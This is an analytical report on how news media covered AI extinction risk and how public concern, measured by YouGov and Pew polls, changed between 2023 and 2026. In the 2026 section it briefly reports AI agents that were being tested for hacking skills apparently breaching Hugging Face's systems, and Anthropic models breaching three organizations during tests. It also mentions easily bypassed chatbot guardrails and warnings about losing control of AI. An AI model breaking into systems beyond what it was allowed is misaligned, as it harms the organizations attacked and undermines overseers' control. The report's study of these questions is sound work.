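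In a follow-up, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers sorted harms reported in six countries' news into seven categories from an MIT catalogue of AI risks. None of the categories was specifically about extinction. The closest, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", appeared in 20% of the American articles reporting harms. This category also included everyday failures, such as a chatbot with guardrails that users can easily get around, so the 20% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 7%, even though the articles came from the same database and period. If the 20% were quoted as the share of coverage about "AI safety", readers could mistake it for the share about extinction.

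The follow-up also compared American outlets by political leaning. When writing about the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilization, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on what current systems do badly. In the larger study, 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on harms mentioned existential risk, against 6.8% for left-leaning outlets, a fairly small gap. The most striking figure was 23.1%, for right-leaning outlets in Australia and its neighbours, but the sample included so few of these outlets that a handful of articles could have produced it.

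In all of these percentages, a *TIME* cover has the same weight as a short item that almost nobody opened. In a Freethink article on the AI panic, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt mentions a Guardian writer who said his piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases. If existential risk were the subject of 2.8% of AI articles and each drew five times as many readers as any other, it would account for about 13% of the reading. One pair of articles can't show that this ratio is typical, but it suggests how a small part of the news could become a larger part of what people remember.

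### Who gets quoted

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, examined eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets and found that more sources came from industry than from any other group. Rasmus Nielsen, a former director of the institute, gives the main figures in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement, and 33% of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

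Zai and colleagues found a more even balance between business people and scientists in their eight newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022. Their coders recorded who was speaking each time an article put forward a view of AI. Journalists accounted for 62.6% of these views, business people for 13.4%, scientists for 11.5% and politicians for 3.2%. Business people supplied about 36% of the views that did not come from journalists, and scientists about 31%. The British study's higher ratio of industry to academic sources may reflect its earlier period or its choice of outlets. It also counted sources, while Zai and colleagues counted views, so a scientist who put forward three views in one article would count three times in their data.

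When Zai and colleagues had software identify the speakers in the same newspapers, politicians came first with 32.8% and journalists fell to 14.6%. The software counted people whose names were the subjects of sentences, so it would count "The chancellor visited a robotics laboratory" as a politician's contribution, even if she had no opinion about AI. Reporters rarely name themselves in their own articles, so the software missed most of what they argued. The hand coding is more believable on who gets to interpret AI for readers.

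The number of influential voices is small among both experts and journalists. Ryazanov and colleagues describe an earlier study of thirty years of American and British coverage, in which ten people received 70% of the space given to AI scholars. In another study, a single New York Times reporter, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four outlets. If a few of these people become more worried, coverage could change noticeably without any wider change among scientists or journalists.

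Whom an article quotes also correlates with how favourable it is. In the three American papers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 155 of the 208 articles cited someone from a company and only eight cited an activist. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited no such person. This doesn't prove that the sources changed the reporters' minds, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and one covering a wrongful arrest will call someone else. Reporters still mainly stressed costs in 21% of the articles that cited only people with a stake, often by adding their own criticism.

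Before ChatGPT, researchers could reasonably expect industry sources to be optimistic about AI. That became harder after AI executives signed the 2023 extinction statement. A coder who records only that a speaker works for an AI company would put a sales pitch and a warning of human extinction in the same category. Former employees were already more critical. Of the 32 articles that cited them, 56% mainly stressed drawbacks. Many recent warnings have come from people who had just left AI companies, so future studies will need to record what sources say about the danger as well as where they work.

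Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that 18 of the most visited free news sites published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. They used software to tag the words in each sentence about AI by the kind of situation they described, such as making a statement or leading an organization. Linguists call these situations semantic frames, which are narrower than Entman's frames. Words for statements and leadership became more common after the release. The researchers think this is because articles quoted experts more and paid more attention to executives and politicians, though some of the statements came from chatbots.

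### Whether the tone is alarmed or favourable

Most research on coverage before ChatGPT found it more favourable than alarmed. In the New York Times between 1986 and 2016, Fast and Horvitz counted two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones. The workers who classified the articles agreed only 70% of the time, but random mistakes would tend to shrink the gap rather than create it. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who concluded that evaluations of AI were largely positive.

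Vicsek and colleagues analysed 208 articles about AI published in elite American newspapers before ChatGPT. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%, but this favourable lean came mostly from the Wall Street Journal, a business newspaper that published 100 of them. Benefits led there by 58% to 27%, while costs led in the New York Times by 43% to 38% and in the Washington Post by 50% to 29%. If each paper had counted equally, the result would have been about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

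The method of coding can reverse the result. In Zai and colleagues' newspapers, human coders found that favourable views prevailed when articles discussed progress or the economy, but unfavourable views prevailed on both subjects when software inferred tone from word patterns. The researchers think the software handled context poorly. An article about a program that detects cancer, for example, may contain many negative words even though the news is good.

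After ChatGPT's release, the tone became more worried. Across the 18 news sites, the share of articles with at least one danger-related term in a sentence about AI rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. These terms covered weapons, crime and deception as well as risk, and AI wasn't always the source of the danger. A sentence might describe AI helping to catch a fraudster, for example. Two annotators therefore read 400 of the sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Because all these sentences contained danger-related terms, the annotators' figures don't measure how much of AI coverage overall was alarming.

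Much of the new worry was about matters like fraud and cheating at school. But the share of sentences about vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% according to one annotator and from 16% to 30.5% according to the other. Some of these sentences may have been about extinction, though a phrase like "the dangers of AI" can mean almost anything. The sample ended on 31 May 2023, so it included coverage of the March open letter calling for a pause in AI development but hardly any of the reaction to the extinction statement.

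The number of worrying stories also rose much more than their share of coverage. The 18 sites published about 132 articles a month in the sample before ChatGPT and 842 a month afterwards. Given the shares above, about 300 articles used danger-related language in the first six months and about 2,260 did in the next six. A regular reader could have seen seven or eight times as many such stories, though their share rose by only seven percentage points.

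Headlines may have been more alarming than the articles under them. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins analysed 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. Freethink reports that 13% were about positive uses. The other 87% weren't necessarily frightening, because a headline about a product launch or a change in school rules may be neither positive nor frightening. Vicsek and colleagues mention a preprint in which Karanouh argued that positive coverage still dominated after ChatGPT's release, so the balance of tone in 2023 remains disputed.

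In *Less hype, more drama* (University of Manchester), João Magalhães and Rik Smit doubt that a scale from alarm to enthusiasm fits the coverage. They studied the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. All three tended to present AI as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and commonly compared it to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. A story that treats AI as unstoppable can make it sound both frightening and impressive, and coders who have to mark the story as positive or negative would miss that combination.

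Studies of more recent coverage are fewer and narrower. For Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers hand-coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. They rated 47% positive and 32% neutral, leaving about a fifth negative. Stories about how companies use AI can be expected to be optimistic, so this result can't represent AI news as a whole.

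Favourable coverage of AI can coexist with talk of danger. The Wall Street Journal was the most favourable of the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, yet *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% of the Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. The 2026 study looked at risks that might affect share prices, which are often regulatory or commercial, so the 7.70% does not measure coverage of extinction.

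*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) covers 12,924 articles from 12 sources and labels each by its moral and tone. Its subtitle refers to a "cautionary bias" in North American news compared with other parts of the world. That may mean American readers see more warnings than others do, but a cautionary story about AI could as easily be about cheating in school as about human extinction. None of the researchers who measured the share of coverage about existential risk looked at coverage after October 2024. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI.

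| Study | Coverage | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | New York Times, 1986–2016 | Two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones |
| Zai and colleagues, by hand | Eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–2022 | Mostly favourable on progress and the economy |
| Zai and colleagues, by software | The same newspapers and period | Mostly unfavourable on progress and the economy |
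| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies, 2021–2022 | Benefits lead in 46% of articles, costs in 37% |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites, six months after ChatGPT | Danger-related language in 44.8% of articles, up from 37.7% |
| Constructive Institute | AI in Danish companies, 2025 | 47% positive, 32% neutral |

### Whether the press overplays or underplays the danger

Weiss-Blatt thinks journalists gave a small movement far too much attention. In her Techdirt essay *2023*, about what she calls the year of AI panic, she traces that year's two open letters to organizations with a few wealthy backers. She estimates that groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good, had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI. In her account, the letters received extensive coverage, newspapers filled their opinion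 pages with doomsday theories, and the most outlandish claims got the best headlines. By the end of 2023, she writes, the movement's concerns "took over the AI industry, AI media coverage, and AI regulation."

Her claim about media coverage is too strong. Existential risk appeared in about 3% of AI articles between January 2022 and October 2024, and in only about one in fourteen articles about harm. She has a better case for the first half of 2023, when warnings tripled as a share of the language in sentences about AI on the 18 news sites. An average over nearly three years could hide a few months in which extinction was much more prominent. But her examples can't show how prominent it was, because she picked striking headlines and didn't count the others.

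She could fairly reply that a small share can still be too large. Existential risk received almost four times as much attention as environmental harm, even though data centres already use energy and water and extinction from AI is still hypothetical. She also writes that campaigners now use phrases like "catastrophic dual-use" and "national security" instead of talking about extinction. If so, a coder looking for existential risk would miss some of their influence. But the size of a movement's budget doesn't show that its money produced the coverage. Some of the people who gave these warnings ran AI companies or had won major scientific prizes, and reporters would probably have quoted them anyway.

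Her complaint about missing context may be better than her complaint about volume. In the Freethink article, she asks reporters to say who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. None of these content analyses measured how often stories about extinction do this. A researcher could count how many of the roughly 1,180 articles on existential risk in the 27-country sample mention a speaker's funders.

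Nielsen makes nearly the opposite criticism. He accepts that sensational stories about killer robots exist, citing Weiss-Blatt's work on them, but argues that industry has led coverage as a whole and that journalists often take companies' claims about AI at face value. The British figures support his argument for 2018, as does the finding that articles were far more favourable when they cited only people with a stake in the product. The low share for existential risk also counts against the complaint he hears from technologists that journalists are obsessed with killer robots.

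He acknowledges, however, that most of the research he draws on came before the boom in generative AI, and that British headlines from 2023 look closer to what Weiss-Blatt describes. Even in the earlier period, reporters were often sceptical. Vicsek and colleagues found more articles saying that AI had fallen short of its promises than articles making grand promises for it. Quoting industry sources is also a poor sign of uncritical reporting, because a journalist can quote an executive to contradict him.

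Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, newspapers helped the companies selling it and gave too little room to people who wanted to resist it. On that view, an article about extinction could serve the industry's interests as much as an article about a miracle cure. This is plausible for some stories, but it doesn't fit the many reports in 2023 of calls to pause AI development, because people who call for a pause don't think that development is inevitable.

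Nielsen is more accurate about AI coverage before ChatGPT, and Weiss-Blatt about the months just after its release. Neither shows how much attention extinction deserves, because that depends on how likely it is. A 3% share of AI articles is remarkably little if Hubinger's estimate is right, but too much if the Yale executives who said extinction could never happen are right.

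## When coverage rose and fell

The 3% share of AI articles that mentioned existential risk is an average, so it can't show when coverage rose and fell.

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of such swings in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). He noticed that Americans' interest in the environment had grown much faster than the environment had changed. He argued that most important domestic problems follow the same course, which he called the issue-attention cycle.

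### Downs's five stages

In the pre-problem stage, some experts are alarmed by a bad situation, but the public pays little attention. Downs thought the problem is usually worse at this stage than later, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. The next stage, "alarmed discovery", often follows dramatic events such as the riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened but also euphoric about how quickly society can fix the problem, partly because American politicians are expected to claim that everything can be solved.

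In the third stage, people realize that solving the problem would take a great deal of money and require large groups to give something up, because the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit millions. Cars, for example, cause smog and traffic jams, but people like having them. Public interest then gradually declines as some people become discouraged, some suppress the thought because it threatens them, and some get bored. By this time, people are usually becoming alarmed about another issue, which holds their attention more easily because it is new.

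The final, post-problem stage is a long period of less attention, with "spasmodic recurrences of interest." Agencies and programmes that the government created during the alarm usually survive, so the problem gets more attention on average than it did before the public discovered it.

Downs described boredom as one of three reactions, and the other two are quite different from issue fatigue. The cycle therefore only partly supports the claim that audiences tire of warnings, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for that.

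He also didn't expect every problem to go through the cycle. Those that do generally have three characteristics to some degree. First, only a minority of people, usually fewer than 15%, suffer from the problem themselves. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being exciting. For example, Americans lost interest in the causes of the riots once they no longer saw riots on television every night.

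### Why issues come back

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) pointed out that Downs had relied on his own perception rather than on counts, and that he was unclear about whether the cycle applied to most problems or only some. Peters and Hogwood tested the idea using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, so government activity did come in cycles.

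But activity rarely fell back to where it had started. In five policy areas that the researchers could compare, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Some areas had more than one peak. Natural resources had 26% of its reorganizations in the 1930s, 8% in the 1950s and 29% in the 1970s. These figures measure changes to government departments rather than public attention, but Peters and Hogwood found that the busiest periods came during or just after the peaks in public concern.

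The main later criticism is that many issues return in repeated waves, with climate change the usual example. In *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, Hulme expected that if the latest wave of media attention was passing, others would follow. He credited Downs with recognizing this, and Downs did mention recurrences, but as something that happens after an issue has left the centre of public concern. If attention comes in waves, a later one can be larger than the first, and a quiet year is little evidence that the public has finished with the issue.

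*Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of Downs's article, notes that the economy is a perennial concern in Gallup's surveys of the most important problem, while most other issues come and go.

### From the pause letter to the books of 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with its twenty-two-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) thought the May statement had captured more public and media attention than any other such effort by the time they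 wrote.

All of these events were statements or meetings, and no AI system had caused a disaster. There had been technical news, however, since ChatGPT was only a few months old when the pause letter appeared. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research that found coverage of generative AI spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates, and 2023 had plenty of both.

There is little evidence that 2024 was a quieter year, though people often remember it that way. The 27-country study of AI harms covered ten months of 2024 but gave one figure for its whole period, with none for 2024 alone. If attention to extinction did fall that year, a lack of news was not the reason, because warnings continued. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks. That September, California's governor vetoed a bill meant to prevent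 AI catastrophes.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* reports that the yearly share of Wall Street Journal articles related to AI risk rose especially sharply after 2022. Yearly figures can't show a lull of a few months, but these make it unlikely that the press lost interest in the dangers of AI in general. Articles about extinction could still have become a smaller share of this coverage as articles about fraud, lawsuits and unemployment increased.

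In 2025 the warnings became longer and more detailed. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, appeared in April. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A month later, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

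Trippenbach and colleagues thought that *AI 2027* had gained media attention only briefly. Soares seems to have been disappointed too. A year after his book came out, he said that the message "never broke containment until now", according to *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times.

### What search figures can show

Trippenbach and colleagues also reported that searches for "AI extinction" stayed "extremely low" through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

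It is easy to misread such figures. Google Trends, the usual source, does not show how many people searched for something. It divides the searches for a term by all the searches made in the same place and period, then rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100:

Index for a month = 100 × (the term's share of searches that month ÷ the highest monthly share on the chart)

Suppose people in a country make 10 billion searches a month, and 1,000 of them are for "will AI kill us all". The next month there are 51,000, an increase of 5,000%. On a chart of its own, the phrase would rise from 2 to 100, but it would still account for only about one search in 200,000. If the chart also included "weather", with 50 million searches, the phrase would peak at 0.1 and its line would look flat.

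Searches for "AI extinction" could therefore have been extremely low throughout 2023 and still have risen sharply in the week of the extinction statement. A frightened person may also be more likely to type a question than a phrase that sounds like a headline. Someone who has just read an article about the statement may see no need to search for it.

The researchers were arguing that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, but their comparison is still informative. The same search data showed a strong response to the suicide stories, so people did turn to Google when a story about AI affected them enough.

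Search counts are harder to find than indexes. The News International's *AI anxiety rankings* describes a study by the website VIP-Grinders, which used Google's advertising tool to estimate American searches for 47 terms related to AI. "AI in healthcare" had about 250,000 searches a year, and fears of AI taking over the world had roughly a third as many, or about one for every 4,000 Americans. But "Will AI take over the world" was almost five times as common as "Will AI take my job".

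These numbers are rough at best. The study estimated 1.13 million searches a year nationally, with almost 1.1 million of them in California, New York and Texas. That leaves fewer than 50,000 for all the other states, but the study's estimate for Wyoming and Vermont alone was nearly 55,000.

### The wave of 2026

In February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay about the progress of AI in general. He began by asking readers to think back to February 2020, just before the pandemic, according to Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian article based on a New York Times essay. *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026) reported that Shumer's post got well over 100 million views.

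In March, the filmmaker Daniel Roher released a documentary about the risks of AI. It had a mixed reception, and Roher told the Journal he had expected it to make a bigger impact. The podcast episode about why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse came out the same month.

That summer, reporters had more concrete events to cover. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack that had breached its systems that month. OpenAI later found that the attackers were probably AI agents it was testing for hacking skills. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests.

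Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday, 8 September. The Journal published his warning that day, and Anderson Cooper interviewed him on CNN. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% then spread through outlets including CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The two researchers' posts together drew hundreds of millions of views. Late-night host Jimmy Kimmel wondered on air why people weren't taking the danger more seriously, and suggested it was "too much for us to wrap our heads around."

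The Journal's reporters found people discussing extinction where it had rarely come up before. Two parents stopped a congressman at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on. A pastor in Miami got questions about AI at Bible study. Soares sold more books that Wednesday than he usually did in a week.

Page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold to a record. Searches for "will AI kill us all" rose more than 5,000% from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*. Searches for water purification tablets and for instructions on making stone tools rose more than 500%.

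The Wikipedia figure is more useful than the search figure because it counts page views, and the record shows that the article drew more views that week than in any earlier wave, including the one in 2023. The 5,000% rise in searches may not be a precise measurement. Google Trends labels a search a "breakout" when it has grown by more than 5,000%, often because hardly anyone had searched for it before, and the reported figure may simply be that threshold.

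Social media views are an even weaker measure. Someone who scrolls past a post can count as a view, and the same person may see it several times.

The coverage soon included its own critics. Stewartson dismissed the warnings two days after the resignation. The next day, AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) asked whether AI could really kill everyone and reminded readers of the 2023 statement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for coordination to control the speed of AI development. The story was four days old by then, so his essay can't have started the wave of coverage, though it may have prolonged it.

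Two days later, Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of an apocalypse drew attention away from data centres and military AI. On the same day, Bode (2026) made a similar complaint about neglected regulators in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*. He returned to the subject ten days later in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026). A count of articles mentioning extinction would include all three, so it would measure how much people argued about the danger rather than how many writers believed in it.

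### October to December 2026

The measurements of the wave stop in September, so coverage in the following months can only be judged from examples. The warnings continued. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the research group METR released a report on Anthropic. It concluded that AI development there, measured by test scores, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. The news at the time was mostly about the midterms, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

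Some researchers now gave much shorter deadlines than Coxon had. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), a Business Times column, quoted him while covering Anthropic's first day on the stock market, when its shares rose 17% above their offer price.

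The subject was still in the news at the end of November. For Thanksgiving, the New York Times published a guide to discussing AI doom with one's family, and Wired ran an article about families fighting over AI. *NYTimes Out* (2026), published by Twitchy, a conservative site that objects to such articles, mocked both.

Attention has probably fallen since September. It rarely stays at a record level for long, and Christiano's warning seems to have drawn far less attention than Coxon's, although it was more alarming. But attention probably hasn't fallen to its spring level, since editors would be unlikely to publish a holiday guide to a subject they thought readers had forgotten. A researcher could test this fairly easily using the daily page views that Wikipedia publishes for its articles.

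The election could explain a fall in November without any fatigue.

### How well the cycle fits

Parts of Downs's model fit AI well, though the record since 2023 does not follow his sequence.

| Stage | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Researchers argued about the danger for years while the public took little notice. | The danger was probably not greater then than later, since AI systems were much weaker. |
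| Alarmed discovery and euphoria | Alarm spread in the first half of 2023 and again in September 2026. | Few people seem to have expected a quick solution. |
| Realizing the cost | Slowing AI would cost companies, investors and users something. | There is little sign that the public weighed those costs before its attention drifted in 2023. |
| Gradual decline | Attention probably fell after 2023 and after September 2026. | The second fall may have been due to the elections. |
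| Post-problem | The AI safety institute that Britain founded in 2023 outlived the first wave. | By Wikipedia's count, the recurrence in 2026 was larger than the original discovery. |

The last row is the most serious problem for the model. Downs expected an issue to return from time to time after its moment at the centre of public concern had passed. If 2023 was that moment, the response in 2026 should have been smaller. The model could still fit if 2023 was part of the pre-problem stage and the real discovery came with Coxon, but it doesn't predict much if its users can move the stages around after the fact.

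The three conditions also apply only awkwardly. The condition about suffering is hard to apply because nobody is suffering from AI-caused extinction. The condition about benefits fits better, since about half of American adults have used chatbots and some people have become very rich from AI. How exciting the issue is varies from week to week, because the end of the world makes an exciting headline but on most days there is nothing new to show.

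### Events or statements

The wave of 2026 began with a statement. The Hugging Face attack had been public since 16 July, but if the search figure is right, people searched for "will AI kill us all" more than fifty times as often in September as in August. People worried about the attack may have searched for other things, such as how to protect their passwords. Even so, news of AI systems breaking into real companies did not by itself lead many people to ask Google whether AI would kill them.

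The Hugging Face attack may still have made people more receptive to Coxon's warning. A similar resignation from Anthropic in February had reached far fewer people, and one difference is that reporters could now connect Coxon's warning to an actual incident. Rakesh Shah, an executive at a cybersecurity company, told the Journal that the posts and the attack had together changed how his customers talked about the risk. The suicide stories of 2025 show that concrete harm can also prompt people to search online without a famous scientist's warning.

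Palladium's history of technological fears gives an older example. In the nineteenth century, British and other intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilization would collapse, but the public took almost no notice. The fear that modern weapons would destroy civilization became widespread only after the First World War showed what those weapons could do.

Coxon's statement probably set off the wave, and the summer's events probably made it larger. It also helped that a major newspaper and CNN covered him on the first day, and that a colleague who still worked at Anthropic supported him with an easily quoted number. Allies of the Trump administration and the tech industry suggested that nonprofits had coordinated his exit. Coxon told the Journal that he had consulted other people who had left AI companies but had made the decision himself, and that nobody could have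 manufactured such a response.

He may also have been lucky, since a post that spreads early can keep spreading mainly because many people have already shared it. Shumer's essay reached more than 100 million views in February without a cyberattack to draw attention to it.

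## What repeated polls show about public concern

Attention to AI doom reached a record in September 2026, but page views and searches can't show whether people were more worried about it than in 2023. Pollsters can measure that change only by asking the same question over several years, and few have. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys about AI capture opinion at only one moment.

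YouGov has the most useful series of polls on extinction. Since April 2023 it has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". They can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure. The figure in headlines is usually the combined share who are very or somewhat concerned.

### A fall and a recovery

YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the first poll in the series, surveyed 20,810 adults shortly after the letter calling for a pause in AI development and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% when YouGov repeated the question in November. The lowest share, 36%, came about a year later, according to an article by MarketingProfs, a website for marketers. Concern was back at 43% by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and was 45% the following spring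 (YouGov, 2026).

| Interviews | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
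| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

After three years of warnings, then, concern was within a point of where it had started.

In September 2026, YouGov found that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Assuming that liberals, conservatives and everyone else each made up a third of the public, overall concern would be about 48% if the last group matched political independents that April (38%), or about 55% if it matched liberals. Overall concern was therefore probably around 50%, the highest in the series, but an estimate built from two groups could easily be a few points out.

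### Which changes are larger than chance

YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its recent polls. A comparison of two polls needs a wider margin, because either poll can be off:

Margin for a change = √(first poll's margin² + second poll's margin²)

For two polls with margins of 4 points, this comes to √(16 + 16), or about 5.7 points.

The fall from 2023 to 2024 is clearly larger than sampling error would explain. The first poll, in April 2023, was so large that its own margin of error was only about 1 point, so a fall of a little over 4 points would have exceeded sampling error. The actual fall was 10 points. The fall from November 2023 was 7 points, also above the threshold of about 5 for that comparison.

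The 6-point rise from March to June 2025 barely exceeds the 5.7 points needed to stand out from chance. YouGov publishes whole numbers, so the unrounded rise could have been just over 5 points, which would not be enough. Averaging pairs of polls gives stronger evidence of a recovery. The two low readings average 36.5% and the next two average 44%, a difference of 7.5 points. Combining two polls of this size cuts the margin of error to about 2.8 points, so a difference between the pairs has to exceed only about 4 points to stand out from chance.

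The other changes between consecutive readings, including the 3-point fall during 2023 and the 2-point rise from June 2025 to April 2026, could all be noise.

The share of people who were *not* concerned was 40% in April 2023, 47% that November and 38% in April 2026. If three years of headlines had made Americans dismissive, this share should have ended higher than it began. The main change was in the "not sure" group, which grew from 13% to 18%. Among people who gave an opinion, about 54% were concerned at both ends of the series.

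YouGov selects respondents from a large pool of volunteers and weights their answers to match the population on characteristics such as age, race, education and past votes, but all of these margins are calculated as if its samples were random. If people who join such pools are unusually anxious about technology, every reading will be too high. This would affect the trend less if the pool's bias stayed about the same.

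### Changes in who answered and what came before

Some of the polls covered all US adults and others only adult citizens, but this probably made little difference. If non-citizens were a twelfth of adults, their level of concern would have to differ from citizens' by 12 points to move the total by one point.

Earlier questions in the interview could matter more. In the first poll of April 2023, people had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity." After critics objected, YouGov redesigned the survey and ran it again a few days later. It dropped the question about intelligence and put the pause question after the one on extinction. It also listed AI alongside eight other things that might end humanity, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The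 total was again 46%.

That result is reassuring, though the changes to the survey may have cancelled out. The new survey no longer primed people with the letter, but it began by asking them how soon the human race might end, which could also have raised their concern.

Answers to another question in the same two polls were less stable. Support for a six-month pause was 69% in the first poll and 61% about a week later among the third of respondents who got exactly the same wording. The letter may already have been fading from the news, or the new question order may have affected answers. The 8-point drop probably happened too quickly for audience fatigue to explain it.

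By April 2026, the extinction question was the last of the 30 that YouGov published from that survey. Respondents had already been asked about deepfakes, job losses, harmful weapons and whether AI should make decisions about deadly force. These earlier questions could have raised the 45% by a few points.

The December 2024 reading has a different problem, because the people in that sample seem to have been relaxed about AI in general. MarketingProfs reports that 72% were not concerned about losing their jobs or hours to AI, so at most 28% were. In YouGov's other polls between July 2023 and April 2026, 34% to 36% of workers had that concern. The comparison is loose because MarketingProfs doesn't make clear whether the 72% refers to workers or to all respondents. But it suggests that either the sample was unusual or Americans were calmer about AI in general that winter.

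YouGov got almost the same result on extinction in March 2025, so an unusual sample can't be the full explanation. By then the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively had already risen from 34% to 40%. People became gloomier about AI in general a few months before they became more concerned about extinction.

### Pew's series on concern and excitement

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, has asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question is about AI in general, so someone could be more concerned than excited because of a bad experience with a customer service chatbot. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The figures are from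 Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. With samples of that size, a change in the total has to exceed about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from chance, and no change since 2023 has been that large. Pew's series has no dip like the one in YouGov's.

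Pew could have missed a dip that lasted one winter, because its interviews took place in August 2024 and June 2025, while YouGov's two low readings came in December and March. Another possibility is that Americans became less worried about extinction specifically while their broader unease about AI held steady. YouGov's question about AI's effect on society favours the first explanation, because its lowest reading was also in December 2024.

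Pew's series has the large advantage of starting before ChatGPT. Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, far more than in any later year. YouGov's extinction series began when the pause letter was already in the news, so its 46% may include any effect of the first headlines. Coverage could have raised concern quickly in early 2023 and added little after that. The sudden arrival of chatbots could also have caused the rise by itself, and Pew's figures can't separate the two effects.

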